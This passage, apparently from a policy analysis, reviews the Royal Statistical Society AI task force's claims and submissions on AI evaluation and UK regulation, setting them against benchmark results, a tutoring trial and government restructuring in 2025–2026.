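The task force's argument that impressive systems can be unreliable is much better supported. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The best five models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but their average fell to about 86% when they had to be right on repeated tries and on close variants of the same question. Questions about what is in an image accounted for 73% of all wrong answers.

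The researchers built the test from questions that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong, so the models would probably score higher on everyday questions. The gap between single tries and consistent success is still a good argument for repeated testing. Everett made a similar argument about research that uses AI in his interview with the Royal Statistical Society. He said that the same model, data and prompt may not give the same output twice, so scientists need to measure and report how stable their results are.

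The evidence on guessing is more mixed. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, tests their factual knowledge with *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. The test's "hallucination rate" measures how often a model gives a wrong answer, rather than a partial answer or none, when it fails to answer correctly. At the start of November 2026, the lowest rates were 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for its Gemini 4 Carbon.

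Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 answered the most questions correctly (68%), but its overall score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, was only 46. It must therefore have answered about 22% of the questions wrongly, or roughly two thirds of those it did not get right. A buyer who looked only at accuracy would have missed this, which is the task force's point about single figures. The two Google models show that an LLM can decline to answer when it doesn't know. This counts against the task force's statement that most such tools have no natural way to signal the limits of their competence, at least if that is meant to describe a lasting feature of the technology.

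### The case without the slogan

Most of the recommendations do not depend on the claim about thinking. In the study of exam marking, for example, researchers measured the disagreement between human markers with the same statistical tools that they used on AI. People think, but their work still needs this kind of testing because they make mistakes, and some make more than others. AI needs it for the same reason, whether or not it thinks. *Regulating AI*, a later report from the Royal Statistical Society, makes its case almost entirely in these terms, as questions about accuracy, differences between groups, changes in data, explanation and uncertainty.

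The exceptions are the recommendations on education and the AI Playbook, which are partly about what people should believe AI is. A lesson that LLMs only repeat likely patterns would now mislead pupils and civil servants, unlike a lesson on how to check an AI system's answers.

Statisticians can also argue for their role without defining AI. The Institute of Mathematical Statistics' *the statisticians axioms* (2025) starts from what statisticians are good at, such as measuring uncertainty and formal evaluation, and concludes that they should act as AI's "auditors and calibrators".

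The overstatement was partly deliberate. Everett wrote that the paper was meant to make "a provocative case" that would start conversations among members and in government. The slogan seems to have attracted readers, but those who have watched AI settle famous conjectures may dismiss the sound advice on testing along with the claim about thinking.

The published responses have mostly been friendly, though the two described here did not test the paper's central claim. Within days, Ron Wasserstein (2026), executive director of the American Statistical Association, recommended the paper to the association's members in *Statistics and AI*. Flynn (2026), in *RWDS Big Questions*, described a panel that Real World Data Science held on how to make the role of statistics in AI more visible. The panel opened with the old joke that AI is statistics in a new frame, then discussed how statisticians might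 explain their work better.

The Society invited criticism of the phrase "AI is Statistics". In April, Real World Data Science's *Call for Submissions* (2026) described it as "intentionally provocative" and a simplification, and asked for pieces that would challenge or expand it. Everett said a series of responses was on its way. None seems to have appeared by early December 2026, although there may be replies elsewhere.

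## What has it asked of government and regulators, and with what result?

The task force began advising ministers more than a year before it published *AI is Statistics*. On 22 January 2025 it responded to the AI Opportunities Action Plan, the government's programme to train more AI professionals, spread the use of AI and make the UK a developer of the technology as well as a user.

### A bigger job for AISI

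The task force supported these goals but thought the plan neglected evaluation. In the response, which the Royal Statistical Society issued as its own position paper, the task force argued that most organisations will buy AI tools rather than build them, so they need staff who can choose a tool that works, monitor it in use and retrain it from time to time. It also wanted more detail on how AISI would develop the means to test the most advanced models.

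It regretted that the plan did not give more weight to accreditation and chartered status for people who work with AI, and suggested that the RSS could accredit the new AI degrees. The Society would gain from this, since it already awards chartered status and accredits courses. Accreditation may still be a good idea, but the task force gave no evidence that accredited staff choose or run AI systems better than others.

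In its boldest request, the task force called for "general regulation" of AI in both the public and private sectors. It suggested making AISI a statutory body responsible for ensuring that all AI in the UK, or run on UK citizens' data, is ethical and open to audit. The Royal Statistical Society's *RSS welcomes AI Opportunities Action Plan* words this more cautiously, proposing "potentially" making AISI a statutory auditing body.

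The cautious version is easier to defend than a duty to check all AI. The AI Security Institute (AISI) has reported just over 100 technical staff and funding of £66 million a year, which it uses mainly to study the most advanced models. The wider duty would also cover a supermarket's stock forecasts and a small firm's recruitment software. The task force did not explain how AISI would decide what counts as ethical, or what it could do to a company that failed its checks.

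### Two schemes for trying out AI

In spring 2025 the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) proposed AI Live Testing, a scheme to help firms test AI products in real market conditions. The Society replied in June. The Royal Statistical Society's *RSS Response to Financial Conduct Authority Proposal for AI Live Testing* (2025) lists five obstacles that firms meet before they can put a model into use:

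- Large, varied data sets are expensive to put together, and a model can learn past mistakes and biases from them.
- Published models rarely work in a firm's own systems without a good deal of adaptation, and they can become erratic as new data move away from the training data.
- Developers compare many models on the same few public tests, so the best scorer may do badly elsewhere.
- Few developers report how much a result could vary, and firms hesitate to hand decisions to something they can't predict.
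- The industry has few shared standards, and the main international one, ISO 42001, takes a lot of work to meet.

The RSS broadly supported the scheme but feared that firms would treat taking part as regulatory approval, despite the disclaimer. It asked who would pay if a test went wrong. It also wanted the FCA to study how AI systems behave together, because a model that is safe alone may be unsafe in a market with many others.

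The Society did not credit this response to the task force, although the introduction describes the task force. A leftover file path in the document contains the name of Benjamin Mawdsley, a member of the task force's evaluation subgroup, so at least one member probably worked on it.

In September the Financial Conduct Authority summarised 67 submissions in its *Summary of Feedback Received on the Engagement Paper proposing AI Live Testing* (2025). The passage on why AI is hard to deploy closely follows the RSS response, including its points about models that are not ready "out of the box" and plans for when the software crashes. A line about AI systems "chained together in agentic workflows" is also nearly identical.

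However, the FCA explained that it had reused respondents' own words where it could and that the summary did not set out the FCA's views. It had also opened applications in July, two months before publishing the summary. Someone at the FCA evidently read the response and found it useful, but there is no evidence that the scheme changed as a result. In the summary, the FCA did not mention the fear of mistaken approval and instead reported that respondents saw value in more "regulatory comfort". In July 2025 Everett wrote that the RSS would offer support to the FCA and other regulators. He did not mention a meeting with the FCA in any of his four later updates.

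The task force did write the next submission, on the AI Growth Lab, according to the Royal Statistical Society's *What the AI Growth Lab gets right*. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *AI Growth Lab* (2025) explains that the government intended the Lab for AI products "that current regulation hinders".

In the Royal Statistical Society's *RSS Submission to AI Growth Lab Call for Evidence* (2026), the task force said the Lab would make AI "somewhat easier" to develop or adopt, but that regulation did not seem to be the main obstacle. It blamed a shortage of skilled staff, poor data and the difficulty of matching data to models. It gave no figures for this, relying only on its members' experience.

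It wanted the Lab to admit only projects with a concrete plan for measuring success and a commitment to share what they learned. Testing would take place on secure computers that the Lab controlled, with full records of every change.

The government also asked whether it should have a faster way to make rule changes permanent after a successful pilot. The task force said no, because firms in the Lab would have an interest in looser rules and their results should not replace normal scrutiny. It could have added that firms which volunteer for a supervised trial and pass its entry test are likely to be more careful than those that would use the relaxed rules afterwards, so the pilot would make the change look safer than it is.

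The task force did not answer the questions about which rules the Lab should be able to relax and which it should never relax. Ministers therefore learned a lot about how the task force would run a trial, but little about what it would allow a trial to test.

The Society made two more submissions that spring, one on competition policy in March and one on AI and personalised medicine in the NHS in April. It lists both without crediting the task force.

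### The case for better-equipped regulators

On 8 July 2026 the task force published its most detailed advice on regulation, *AI regulation needs statistics*. It declined to choose between the UK's sector-based approach and the EU's AI Act, which names high-risk uses and sets requirements that providers must meet before putting a system into service. It saw sense in the UK approach because the risks of AI differ between a hospital, a school and a bank. But it was concerned that regulators who know their sector well may not know how to judge an AI model, and it used three case studies to show what they lack.

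Health researchers usually anonymise patient data by removing names and limiting details, such as age and postcode, that could identify someone in combination. The task force argues that AI can still find patterns that identify a person. The risk depends on the data, the model and whatever other data are available, so it can grow after the data are released. Secure research systems do not remove the risk, because someone could combine the published results with other sources. The task force wants regulators to test data against realistic attempts at identification and to repeat the tests as models improve.

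The task force is also worried about reproducibility in health research. Researchers who try to repeat an AI-based study face the element of chance that Everett described, and they may also find that the model is private or that they have less computing power. The task force concludes that exact repetition is no longer realistic as a general standard, and that researchers should instead report how stable their results are.

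The Information Commissioner's Office covers data protection, the Health Research Authority covers research ethics, the medicines regulator covers AI that counts as a medical device, and NHS bodies control access to data. According to the task force, none of them is responsible for assessing how reliably AI behaves in research.

The case is plausible, but the task force cites no real incident and no measured rate of re-identification. The gap on anonymity may also be smaller than the task force suggests. Three weeks later, Phillips (2026) wrote in *AI strategy is only as strong as its digital and data foundations*, an article for Civil Service World, that the Information Commissioner's Office already recognises that anonymity is more than a feature of a data set. Part of the reproducibility problem is access to the model. A team that uses an open model and saves the exact version and settings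 can often repeat its work closely, but a team that relies on a commercial model may find that the company has replaced it.

Teachers use AI to plan lessons, write materials and mark work, and the task force warns that fluently written errors could end up in any of these. An AI tutor has to infer what a pupil understands from a few answers and choose what to teach next, so an early misjudgement can lead to others. It might mark a correct answer wrong because the pupil skipped a step. The task force says current AI tutors rarely indicate how uncertain their assessments are.

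The task force found the clearest gap in education. In England, Ofsted inspects schools and Ofqual regulates qualifications, but neither has an explicit duty to check whether AI teaching tools are reliable. Individual teachers have to judge the tools, but lack the information to do so. The task force wants a regulator to require evidence of reliability, bias and suitable uses before a tool enters the classroom and while it is in use.

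In finance, the task force looked at "targeted support", in which a firm makes a recommendation to a group of similar customers without advising each one personally. For example, a suggestion to invest might suit most people in their fifties with large cash savings, but not someone about to pay for a parent's care. Firms rarely explain how they form the groups or which customers their recommendations are less reliable for.

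The FCA already holds firms responsible for the outcome, and the task force agrees that the FCA should not try to regulate every AI tool. The task force asks for clearer guidance on how firms should test tools and how open they should be about the way they group people. The gap in finance is therefore the mildest of the three. Much of the problem would remain if firms formed the groups with a spreadsheet, because it comes from applying group averages to individuals.

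### What a trial of AI tutoring adds

The task force was fair to say in July that evidence on AI tutors was limited, but it did not mention a large trial that was already available. In *Teaching with Gemini* (2026), Google's LearnLM team and Fab AI reported a randomised trial with 1,763 pupils in 48 maths classrooms in Sierra Leone. They asked teachers to use Gemini's Guided Learning feature in half of their weekly lessons for eight weeks, and 69% of pupils engaged with it, more than the researchers had expected. Scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations, enough to move an average pupil ahead of about 60% of the class. The result is imprecise, since the published p-value implies a 95% interval of roughly 0.03 to 0.49. *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* (Google DeepMind, 2026) reported that stronger pupils gained most.

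Because teachers led the lessons, the trial can't show how much pupils would learn by using a tutor on their own, or whether the gain would carry over to another country. The finding about stronger pupils matters in England, where the government has invited companies to build tutors for disadvantaged children.

The trial measured what pupils learned, which the task force does not ask regulators to check. Its list for regulators covers the reliability of a tutor's output, bias and the contexts in which it is safe. A tutor could pass all of these checks without teaching pupils anything. For example, testing its answers would not reveal that pupils rarely opened it. The most useful evidence for a school would be a trial that measures learning, ideally in English classrooms and with separate results for weaker pupils.

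### Five recommendations, and a change of mind

From the three cases the task force drew five recommendations:

| Recommendation | What it would involve |
|---|---|
| Make someone responsible for gaps in regulation | A part of government finds uses of AI that no regulator covers, decides who should take them on and checks regularly that the regulator has the statistical skills |
| Evaluate AI as people actually use it | Regulators expect tests in real settings; government pays for research on methods and produces a "colour book" on AI, like the Treasury's Green Book on public spending |
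| Let regulators demand new evidence | Developers of high-risk systems have to run tests, such as an attempt to identify patients in anonymised data |
| Build statistical skills in regulators | Regulators set up their own statistical teams or share a pool of experts |
| Guide organisations that buy AI | Buyers learn to test a tool where they will use it, audit the rules behind its behaviour and check an updated model before it replaces the old one |

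The power to demand new evidence would probably have the largest effect. Companies have little reason to look for harms that would embarrass them, and a regulator that can only request existing documents cannot make them run new tests. But the task force does not define "high-risk", so it is hard to tell how many companies would face the duty. It also gives no costs for any of the five proposals, although the Society costed its requests in 2023.

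The recommendations also differ greatly from those of January 2025, when the task force wanted general regulation and an AISI responsible for all AI. It would now leave regulation to existing regulators and have one office, in either AISI or its parent department, DSIT, look for gaps. This is close to the central leadership that the RSS asked for in 2023, before the task force existed. The new plan is more workable but weaker, because an office that finds a gap may still have to wait for Parliament to give a regulator new powers. The task force did not mention its earlier proposal or explain why it had dropped it.

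One reason the task force gave for needing the new office is inaccurate. It described the AI Security Institute (AISI) as "focused on existential risk", which usually means a threat to humanity's survival or long-term future. AISI's *Our Research Agenda* lists six areas of risk: cyber misuse, dual-use science, criminal misuse, autonomous systems, societal resilience and human influence. Some of that work concerns catastrophe, but much does not. In *Navigating the uncharted*, AISI's societal resilience team prioritises fraud, emotional dependence on chatbots, overreliance on AI in critical services and instability in financial markets. The team is also interested in how people use AI in education and healthcare, so its work touches on all three of the task force's sectors.

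The conclusion still holds despite the mistake, because AISI does research and informs governments, and its published aims do not include assigning work to regulators. But the description could lose the task force an ally. AISI's programme on the science of evaluations aims to make the measurement of AI more rigorous, much as the RSS asked it to do in 2024.

### Attention so far

The clearest signs of interest have come from other statisticians. Everett reported in May 2026 that *AI is Statistics* had led to discussions with the Office for National Statistics about the office's own use of AI, but he did not describe any outcome. The task force also gave a talk about the paper to government statisticians who work on quality.

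On 2 July Penny Young, the interim chair of the UK Statistics Authority, mentioned the paper in a speech on the state of official statistics. She praised its "bold, pithy title" and used it to remind her audience that AI can produce plausible errors and repeat the biases in its training data (UK Statistics Authority, *Penny Young addresses attendees at the inaugural Chair's reception*, 2026). She announced no policy based on the paper. She said official statisticians should assess AI in the same way as their other models, which is also the task force's view, but she attributed this to the Office for Statistics Regulation.

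These audiences already valued statistics. The harder task was to persuade the people who make AI policy, and in July Everett wrote that the Society was now concentrating on DSIT. Later that month the new prime minister closed the department. According to the Institute for Government, science went to an enlarged business department, digital policy to the culture department, and AI to the Cabinet Office and a new office for the prime minister. The AI Security Institute is now part of the Cabinet Office too.

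Phillips responded quickly in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to closure of DSIT*. She welcomed the promotion of Kanishka Narayan, the Minister for AI, who would now attend Cabinet, but feared that the upheaval could slow work on regulation. In her Civil Service World article, she objected to separating AI policy from data policy, giving the example of patient anonymity, which depends on both the data and the models used on them.

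On 3 August the RSS chief executive, Sarah Cumbers, wrote to the minister, enclosing both of the year's papers. Her letter, *AI policy and the role of statistics in evaluation and regulation* (Royal Statistical Society, 2026), supports the "broad logic" of sector-based regulation. Cumbers highlighted three of the five recommendations: responsibility for gaps, powers to demand evidence, and statistical skills in regulators. She asked for a meeting and did not mention the task force.

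The timing was difficult. The next day, the Times Higher Education's *‘Vital issues’ being missed in post-closure DSIT limbo, say MPs* (2026) reported that a Commons committee was still trying to find out where DSIT's teams would go. But the closure also made the Cabinet Office a more natural place for the requested gap-finding office, since it coordinates departments and now has both AISI and a large share of AI policy.

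No reply from the minister seems to have appeared in public by early December 2026, and there is no sign that the government has adopted any of the five recommendations. In an August interview, Everett told the Royal Statistical Society that staff were contacting the new government and regulators to find the best way to make their case. Unreported meetings may have followed, since the Society prefers to talk to officials privately.
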